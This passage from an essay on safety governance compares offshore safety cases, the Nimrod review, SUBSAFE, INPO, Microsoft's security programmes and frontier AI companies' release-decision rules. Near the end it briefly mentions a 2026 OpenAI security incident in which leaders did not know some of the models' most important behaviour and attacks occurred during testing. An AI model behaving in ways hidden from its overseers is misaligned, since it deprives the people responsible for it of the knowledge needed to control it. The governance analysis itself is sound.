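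The decline is encouraging, but the safety case may not explain all of it. British oil and gas production fell by nearly half in the ten years after its 1999 peak, which is close to the fall in serious leaks. But lower production doesn't necessarily mean fewer leaks, and many platforms were getting old, which could make leaks more likely. There are no comparable figures from before 1992, so nobody knows how many leaks the old system would have allowed. The new system also doesn't prevent every dangerous mistake. Transocean's near-blowout in December 2009 happened in British waters, on a rig that needed an accepted safety case, although the crew shut the well in time.

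### The Nimrod review

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, probably because leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Nimrods had been in service for more than 30 years, and the Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it, and QinetiQ had supported it as independent adviser.

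Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. People who believed this had little reason to look for hazards, and the work became form-filling. BP's managers had taken similar reassurance from their injury rate.

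The Nimrod's safety case also lacked some of the protection that Cullen had wanted. The Ministry was both the customer and the authority that accepted it, and the aircraft kept flying while BAE wrote it. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to convince a separate regulator that can keep its platform shut. But that regulator still relies largely on the operator's description of the hazards, so a long, reassuring document could mislead it too.

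Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change how people used it. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger instead of setting out to prove a system was safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment, with much less work going to outside consultants.

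## Submarines and nuclear power: reforms after the Thresher and Three Mile Island

The Nimrod's safety case rested on the assumption that the aircraft was already safe. The US Navy certifies its submarines on nearly the opposite assumption, that a part is unproven until someone produces a record of testing or inspecting it. It has done so since 1963 under a programme called SUBSAFE, which the Columbia board held up to NASA as a model. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the companies that run American nuclear power stations set up a system for inspecting one another. Both systems are still running, whereas NASA's independent technical authority lasted about a year in its original form.

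### The pipes on the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, was making a deep test dive about 220 miles east of Massachusetts. The crew reported "minor difficulties" to a ship on the surface and said they were trying to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Thresher sank below the depth its hull could withstand, and all 129 people on board died, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the building and maintenance of the US Navy's ships (NAVSEA, 2025).

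Nobody knows exactly what failed on Thresher. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress after the Columbia accident, presents the Navy's best reconstruction. A joint in a seawater pipe probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. During the submarine's last maintenance, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. The Navy sent it to sea even though about 14% of the tested joints were substandard, which means that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been.

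The investigators also asked how the Navy had let this happen. They found poor specifications, poor shipbuilding and maintenance, and incomplete or missing records of the work, according to *Engineering a Safer World* by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

### Evidence for every part

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and issued its requirements that December. The programme aims only to keep water out of the hull and to make sure the crew can surface the submarine if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons, the reactor and workplace injuries. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes SUBSAFE more acceptable and practical, because the strictest rules apply only to equipment that could sink or save the submarine.

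The Navy requires "objective quality evidence" for each part of that equipment, meaning a verifiable statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test. For a weld, this includes the test results and the welder's signature. The Navy won't certify a submarine without these records, even if the work was good. It also doesn't accept estimates of probability, because they usually can't be verified. Under these rules, NASA's managers could not have relied on their figure of 1 in 100,000, and Thiokol would have needed a test showing that cold O-rings sealed.

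Certification also has to remain valid after repairs. Anyone who opens a certified system must record the job, sign for it and show that they have restored the system to its certified condition. This rule should catch faults like Boeing's missing door-plug bolts.

### Three offices that can stop a submarine

The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but may choose only among designs approved by the technical authority, a separate group of engineers. A third office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Sullivan told Congress that any of the three can halt the certification until the problem is resolved, and that the official must address any dissent before approving it.

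Scolese and O'Connor could only object to the 2006 shuttle launch, whereas their counterparts in the Navy would have had the authority to stop it. But the Navy's arrangement needs enough engineers who know the subject, and Sullivan said that repeated staff cuts had left him worried about providing them.

Teams of 20 to 30 people audit the shipyards and contractors. About four-fifths of each team come from other SUBSAFE sites, so they know the work and can use what they learn at their own sites. The Navy also audits its own headquarters every two years, which it began doing after a lapse in the 1980s. Reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", in Sullivan's words, and saw that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy caught this normalization of deviance without first losing a submarine, although the Challenger accident in January 1986 made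 the review more urgent.

The Navy didn't set up the independent safety office until September 1985. By then SUBSAFE had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so its present three-way split, which dates from then, can't fully explain its record. Annual training may be part of the explanation. Each year, headquarters staff who do SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

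### Losses, collisions and faked tests

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and *Engineering a Safer World* counts 15. Either way, the Navy was losing about one every three years. It has lost only one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate. To get her back to sea sooner, the Navy had shortened her overhaul in 1967 and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections and some of the changes it had ordered after Thresher.

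Sullivan said SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion, so the loss is not proof of what happens without the programme. Leveson thinks the most likely cause was an explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons.

Comparison with the long-run average also overstates the programme's effect, because Leveson's list has only three losses between 1945 and 1963, or about one every six years. Even at that slower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since Thresher. Better designs and equipment presumably explain part of the improvement.

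Collisions provide more direct evidence. In January 2005, USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died, but the hull did not flood, the emergency system brought the submarine to the surface, and it returned to port under its own power. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593), April 10, 1963* (2022), written for a shipbuilder's employees, adds that USS Hartford and USS Connecticut also returned after serious collisions. These accidents tested the two abilities that SUBSAFE covers, keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and the submarines retained both.

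The most damaging evidence against the programme comes from a foundry in Tacoma, Washington. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, faked strength and toughness results for about half the steel it produced for the Navy between 1985 and 2017, according to AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts*. The steel was for parts of 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021 and received a 30-month sentence. Her employer, Bradken, paid $10.9 million, although Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government* reports no evidence that its management knew about the fraud before 2017. The Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk, Fox News reported.

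For 32 years, a supplier gave the Navy test results that were partly invented, and the audits did not expose them. An auditor who compares paperwork with requirements can easily miss an invented number. Testing samples of the same steel in a second laboratory would have been much more likely to reveal it. No submarine sank because of the steel, possibly because the designs had extra safety margin or because none of the parts experienced the stresses the tests were supposed to represent.

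### What the Kemeny Commission blamed

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* concluded that the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. It found those failures among the operators, the managers and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The operators had poor training and unclear procedures. According to MIT Technology Review, a manufacturer's head of training proudly told the commission that his most important improvement was to ban engineers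 from teaching operators, because "engineers can't talk so that people can understand them".

The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the regulator, the NRC, was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not made safety its first consideration. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC called it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without solving it.

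Valves of this kind had also failed before. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* argues that with access to a shared record of incidents, operators might have known about those failures and simply closed the valve.

### Hostages of each other

The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, partly to share that kind of information and partly to protect themselves from their worst member. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known book on INPO, describes their position, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The harm to competitors was an externality for a careless company, but it gave them a strong reason to make that company take care.

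INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO works. Its members fund it, and their chief executives fill most of the seats on its board. Its teams regularly visit every plant and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. Many of the inspectors come from other plants, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. At the end of a visit, the team discusses the plant's safety culture with the utility's chief executive, and the plant receives a numerical grade.

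Claims Journal (2010) reported that the chief executives must then attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for the results in front of the others. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. This is good evidence that INPO changed what information reached chief executives, since the same executive ran both kinds of plant.

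If a company doesn't respond, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but suspension would make insurance harder to get. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read INPO's reports on its members, so it can see what precautions they take, as Shavell thought insurers needed to.

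INPO now also monitors the plants between visits. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a utility's head office can compare its reactors with the whole industry's on common measures.

INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, which probably makes people more candid with inspectors. It encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site, but the public can't see them and so can't easily judge whether INPO is strict.

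### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, was a test of what INPO could do about a bad member. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at night. They had done so for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*.

INPO had known for some time that the plant was badly run. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, describes an earlier INPO evaluation that listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the head of the utility that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change. The group thought the company was focused on building and starting up another plant, Limerick.

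In October 1987, INPO inspectors found that Philadelphia Electric had done little since the shutdown. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988, after Pate's criticism became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). In its reply to Pate's letter, the company said he had raised no new issues of substance, but its chief executive, chief operating officer and senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility.

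The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each. It said plant managers at every level "either knew or should have known", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company changed its management.

Austin lost his job over a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone, whereas senior people at GM and Boeing lost theirs after customers had died. INPO's private warnings had not been enough to bring this about. Peer pressure worked once the NRC had closed the plant, which made the problem public and left the company without the plant's output. When staff slept on duty at Peach Bottom again in 2007, the NRC treated them much more mildly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

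### Fewer emergency shutdowns

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) a year. By 2007 most had none, according to INPO. Over the same period, plants' output rose from 63% of the maximum possible to more than 91%. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their former levels. A presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, shows that a closely related measure of availability stayed at about 91% or 92% from 2007 to 2014.

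Scrams are a better measure than the injury rate BP relied on, because each one means a safety system had to act. But they can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every nuclear utility joined it and every plant also faced new NRC rules after 1979, which leaves no comparison group. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to anti-nuclear protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants, and to the regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. It says Congress began to weaken that regulation and enforcement in the 1990s.

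Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid scrams. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that even a simple one costs about $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its safety work had also reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full power. The economist Catherine Hausman's study of plant sales likewise suggests that running a plant for profit need not make it less safe. INPO therefore had an easier task than a safety office whose every recommendation costs money, at least for faults that also stop a plant from generating electricity.

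### The hole at Davis-Besse

A plant can keep running with some dangerous faults. In March 2002 staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the GAO, Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown needed to inspect for cracks.

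According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered this danger in 1993 but judged it unlikely, because they expected somebody to notice a leak before it did much damage. An NRC task force later concluded that the corrosion was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the NRC and the industry had not followed up experience at other plants, the owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together the information it already had.

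INPO evaluates every plant, so it was partly responsible for the failure. Corrosion doesn't trigger an emergency shutdown until something breaks, and a good operating record would have given no warning of it. Afterwards, INPO described shortfalls in the plant's safety culture, made recommendations to every American nuclear station and checked that each had acted on them. In 2004 the industry adopted written principles of safety culture, which INPO then made part of its evaluations. The NRC kept checking on the owner, FirstEnergy, until 2009. The system had missed a known hazard, but the industry, like the Navy in the 1980s, tightened its checks before anybody died.

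### What the two systems needed

SUBSAFE works because the Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. The Navy writes SUBSAFE's requirements into every contract and decides which companies may do the work, so a shipbuilder can't win business by offering a cheaper submarine with worse records. Private contractors employ most of the people involved, which suggests a company can meet such standards and still make a profit.

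The power companies had no single customer, but an accident at one could hurt them all. They also competed very little in 1979, when most had a local monopoly, so a utility lost almost nothing by telling another about a faulty valve. INPO says they kept sharing safety information after some became competitors.

People in both fields also had time to learn. The San Francisco was 26 years old when it hit the undersea mountain, and the main hazards, flooding and an overheated core, have not changed since the 1960s. Even so, the Navy revised its SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first eleven years. Frontier AI companies have many customers, compete directly and replace their models within months. New models may also fail in ways the old ones did not.

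It is not yet clear whether a shared fate is enough to persuade new reactor companies to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to rules that INPO had developed for much larger reactors. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join that year. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that big utilities control the organisation and have little wish to help new competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

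Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of existing plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Peach Bottom is a reason for caution, because INPO found the problems there years before anyone fixed them, and it took an NRC order to close the plant. The newcomers may still join INPO, since insurers refer to its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

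## Microsoft, 2002 to 2026: security as a duty of managers

Unlike nuclear companies, software companies have never had much reason to inspect one another. When a flaw in a program lets a thief into a customer's computer, the customer usually bears the loss, because the licence disclaims the maker's liability. AI companies grew out of this industry and inherited many of its engineers and habits. Microsoft has tried harder than most software companies to change those habits. It told its staff to put security first in 2002 and had to repeat the instruction in 2024.

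### Why insecure software sold well

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. Large software companies, unlike Shavell's judgment-proof company, had enough money to pay for the harm from such failures but seldom had to.

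Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, gains value as more people use it, and is expensive to abandon. A company that attracts many users early can therefore keep them for years. Anderson wrote that under those conditions, a policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational. Windows 95 and 98 had little security because strict controls would have made work harder for the outside developers whose programs made Windows worth buying.

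Customers might have paid more for secure software if they could have recognised it. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, which only the sellers can tell apart. Buyers first offer the average value, $2,000, but the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Certification by an independent tester should help buyers, but under the international scheme of the time, the software company paid the tester and could shop around for one who asked few questions.

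Anderson also gave software companies a respectable defence by arguing that a break-in doesn't prove neglect. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 10%, an error that understates his point.) He did see a partial remedy, because one change, such as a better compiler, can sometimes remove a whole family of bugs.

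### Two months without new features

According to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, the company changed course after three outbreaks of self-spreading programs: "I Love You" in 2000, and Code Red and Nimda in 2001. Code Red took over roughly 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, so owners who had not installed it were partly to blame. But Windows 2000 Server came with the vulnerable web server switched on, and many owners didn't know they were running one. In September 2001, the research firm Gartner advised companies infected by both Code Red and Nimda to look for an alternative to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft's licences still protected it from most lawsuits, but customers could switch to other products.

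In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, explained security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder and chairman, at a two-hour meeting. Howard gave Gates a copy of his book on writing secure code, and Gates later emailed to say he loved it, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every employee that "we need to choose security" when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems.

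Sceptics had reason to doubt Gates. The Register pointed out that Microsoft had changed its Outlook email program, his example of an improvement, only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Gates's initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, but gave it a better chance than the earlier two because it came from the top.

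Microsoft then gave up development time and money to improve security. Some 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. Gates later told customers that the Windows staff's training and review, planned for 30 days, had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002) reported that Craig Mundie, a chief technology officer, would have to answer to Gates if the company failed to follow through.

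### Who could block a release

In 2004 Microsoft turned these practices into a compulsory process, the Security Development Lifecycle, for any product that businesses would use, that handled personal data or that connected to the internet. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Engineers took security training every year.
2. A central security group assigned an adviser to each product team before design began.
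3. Designers wrote a "threat model", which listed what an attacker might want, how they might reach it and what would stop them. They also switched off features that most customers didn't need.
4. Programmers avoided a list of dangerous functions and ran tools that search code for common mistakes. Testers fed the program garbled data to see whether it failed.
5. The central group carried out a Final Security Review before release.
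6. A response team stood ready to fix flaws that people found afterwards.

If the adviser and the product team could not agree, the adviser withheld approval and the product could not ship. The team could then fix the problem or appeal to senior executives, who had the last word. Microsoft's advisers therefore had less power than the Navy's submarine engineers, but they could make a senior executive accept the risk personally, as NASA's chief engineer could in 2006.

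Microsoft measured the results by counting vulnerabilities that became public. The number found in the first year after release fell by 45%, from 119 in Windows XP (2001) to 66 in Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. In Microsoft's database software, the number over three years fell by 91%, from 34 in SQL Server 2000 to 3 in SQL Server 2005.

Microsoft did the counting itself, and the counts have other weaknesses. They depend on how many people are looking for flaws. More researchers were looking by 2007 than in 2002, which would make Vista look worse than it was, but Vista also sold slowly, so attackers had less reason to study it. The totals give a minor flaw the same weight as one that lets an attacker take over the whole computer, and they leave out any that Microsoft found and fixed quietly. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002)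 had warned within days of Gates's memo that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than a list of features.

A single missed flaw can also matter more than the total. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which had just been through the two-month review. Even so, Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reports that ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft agreed that Windows had become much harder to break into. By then many attackers had turned to other companies' programs, such as Adobe's Flash. This shift supports the experts' view better than Microsoft's own counts do.

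### A key that should have been retired

In 2014 Microsoft closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group during a round of layoffs and moved the work into its cloud and legal divisions. It kept the development process, but that process mainly governed how engineers wrote software. By then Microsoft also ran software for customers in its own data centres, where neglecting a routine task could be as dangerous as a coding error.

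In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, and used it to sign passes of their own. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a federal panel of officials and outside experts.

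Microsoft had intended to retire that key in March 2021. Its staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and they stopped altogether after one replacement caused a major outage in 2021. The company had automated the job for business accounts but not yet for consumer accounts, and it had no alert for old keys. A separate error allowed a consumer key to open business accounts. Managers who wanted to avoid trouble had an obvious reason to leave the keys alone, because customers complain about an outage within minutes but don't notice an old key until someone steals and uses it.

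The State Department was able to notice the theft before Microsoft did because it paid extra for detailed logs, which customers on cheaper plans didn't get. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably taken the key from the record of a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that any such record contained the key, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November, but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The board reasonably disagreed, because customers would have believed that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

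The board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had drifted from Gates's instruction. It accepted that any one failing might be understandable, but found that other big cloud companies had strengthened similar systems after an attack on Google in 2009. That comparison relied on the competitors' own descriptions of their defences, which may be flattering. Still, at least one large provider was already using each of the main protections the board recommended, so Microsoft couldn't call them impractical. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with dates, hold leaders at every level to it, and consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved.

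Microsoft's managers may also have set aside warnings from their staff. In 2024 ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, had spent years urging colleagues to deal with a weakness in one of the company's sign-in products. Harris said that managers resisted partly because they feared alarming the federal government while Microsoft was competing for the government's cloud business. Russian hackers later exploited the weakness. Microsoft responded that it had reviewed the issue several times and that protecting customers was always its highest priority.

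### The second attempt

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that Russian intelligence had been reading its senior leaders' email. In May 2024, a month after the board's report became public, the company expanded the programme. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" when they had to choose between security and another priority, almost the same instruction Gates had written 22 years earlier.

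The new programme gave the instruction more structure. Each engineering division now has a deputy chief information security officer, who works with the product teams and sits on a council under the company's security chief. Managers discuss security in every employee's performance review. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. That would be more than twenty times the labour of the 2002 halt, and it far exceeds OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security in 2026. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected that, unlike in 2002, Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products and was rushing to add AI to everything. The objection has some force, because engineers repairing old systems fall behind if colleagues keep adding new ones.

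Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The company had listed 28 objectives in 2025, so if the list hasn't changed, ten were further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that sign-in methods resistant to password theft now cover 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs, and that it has removed 1.4 million unused applications. Like the lowest tier of the oil industry's measures, these figures record routine preventive work. They are useful, but Microsoft chooses and counts them, and they don't show whether fewer attacks succeed. The board that wrote the 2024 report can't check, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

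Evidence from outside the company is mixed. In July 2025 hackers, some of them linked to the Chinese government, used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document software to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Microsoft had issued a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete. The same month a Dutch researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, found that Microsoft's sign-in system for business customers accepted some passes it should have refused, which could have exposed almost any customer. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anybody had used it. It responded much faster than in 2023, but an outsider had again noticed the problem first.

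That July, ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised them, but many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether the engineers' work was safe. The escorts were only nominally responsible for security, much as GM's customers were for keeping their key rings light. Microsoft said it had followed the government's rules, and within days it stopped using engineers in China for this work.

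### Security in the bonus formula

Since July 2024, Microsoft's board has based one-third of the individual performance portion of each senior executive's annual bonus on security. Before that rule took effect, Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year of the Russian break-in, and it cut the bonus roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79 million, because most of it came in shares.

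The incentive is weak. For the year to June 2025, Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million. Individual performance accounted for 30% of it, and security for a third of that, or $750,000. His total pay that year was $96.4 million, so a zero for security would have cost him around 1% of his pay. Windows Central reported that the directors instead praised his team for growth through "innovation, security, and quality".

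His pay for the following year, which included the SharePoint attacks, fell by about 6% to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that attributed the smaller cash bonus partly to lower revenue from Xbox games and services. The article does not suggest that the break-ins reduced his pay.

One argument for keeping the weight small is that directors can't measure security well, and BP's refineries showed the danger of paying people to improve a poor measure. Microsoft's directors use their judgement, which is harder to manipulate than an injury rate but harder for shareholders to check. The rule may matter more lower in the company, where an executive can lose a promotion over a bad security review. Microsoft has not published figures that would show whether it does.

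### The person who may go to court

Most large companies have a chief information security officer, who runs their defences and often takes the blame for a breach. Few of these officers control the product schedule or set their own budgets. Two American cases have made them worry that they could also be punished personally for decisions they share with others.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when two hackers told the company that they had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug-bounty programme. It also had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data, and it told neither the FTC nor the victims. A year later,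 a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The jury convicted him for the concealment, not the breach, but many security officers took the verdict as a warning that a breach could make them criminals. They had better grounds for complaining about unequal treatment. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, although evidence at the trial indicated that he knew about the breach and the payment.

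The second case concerned SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network-management software Russian hackers secretly altered in 2020. About 18,000 customers installed the altered version. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. A statement on the SolarWinds website described strong security practices, while Brown and his colleagues were privately discussing serious weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the fraud claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

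Supporters of personal liability argue that people feel a fine more when they pay it themselves than when their company's shareholders do. A security chief who could be prosecuted also has a good reason to refuse when colleagues ask for a misleading statement. Opponents reply that security chiefs are the wrong people to threaten, because they seldom decide how much the company spends on repairs. The threat could also drive capable people out of the job. And because the SEC built much of its complaint on internal warnings, security staff might decide it is safer not to write them down. This last objection seems the most serious, because the GM, NASA and BP cases all show how much investigators, and sometimes executives, depend on someone having written down the danger.

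The objections are much weaker when the person facing liability controls the money. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The FTC alleged that Rellas had known of security problems two years before a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people, and had never hired a senior executive to take charge of security. If Rellas runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, the order requires him to make sure that it has a security programme.

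## Rules that say who answers for safety in an AI company

The Drizly order gave one named executive a security duty. Frontier AI companies have mostly set such duties themselves and can change them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety rules and follow them, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Union has been the most specific about who inside a company should do what.

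### Who can stop a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether to go ahead with a model and accept the remaining risk. Before that, staff test the model for dangerous ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive.

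OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can overrule him. Altman sat on it when the company formed it in May 2024, but he left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. This gives the committee real power to stop a release, since Kolter has no launch date to meet. But part-time directors depend on what staff tell them, and in July 2026 even the leaders handling OpenAI's security incident did not know about some of the models' most important behaviour. The attacks in that incident also happened during testing, when there was no release to halt.

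Google DeepMind spreads safety decisions across several councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Under the 2025 versions, when a model approaches one of these levels, the company must prepare a response plan and send it to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. The framework names no individual who has the final say. GM also sent difficult questions to committees, and Valukas later struggled to find anyone who had made a decision.

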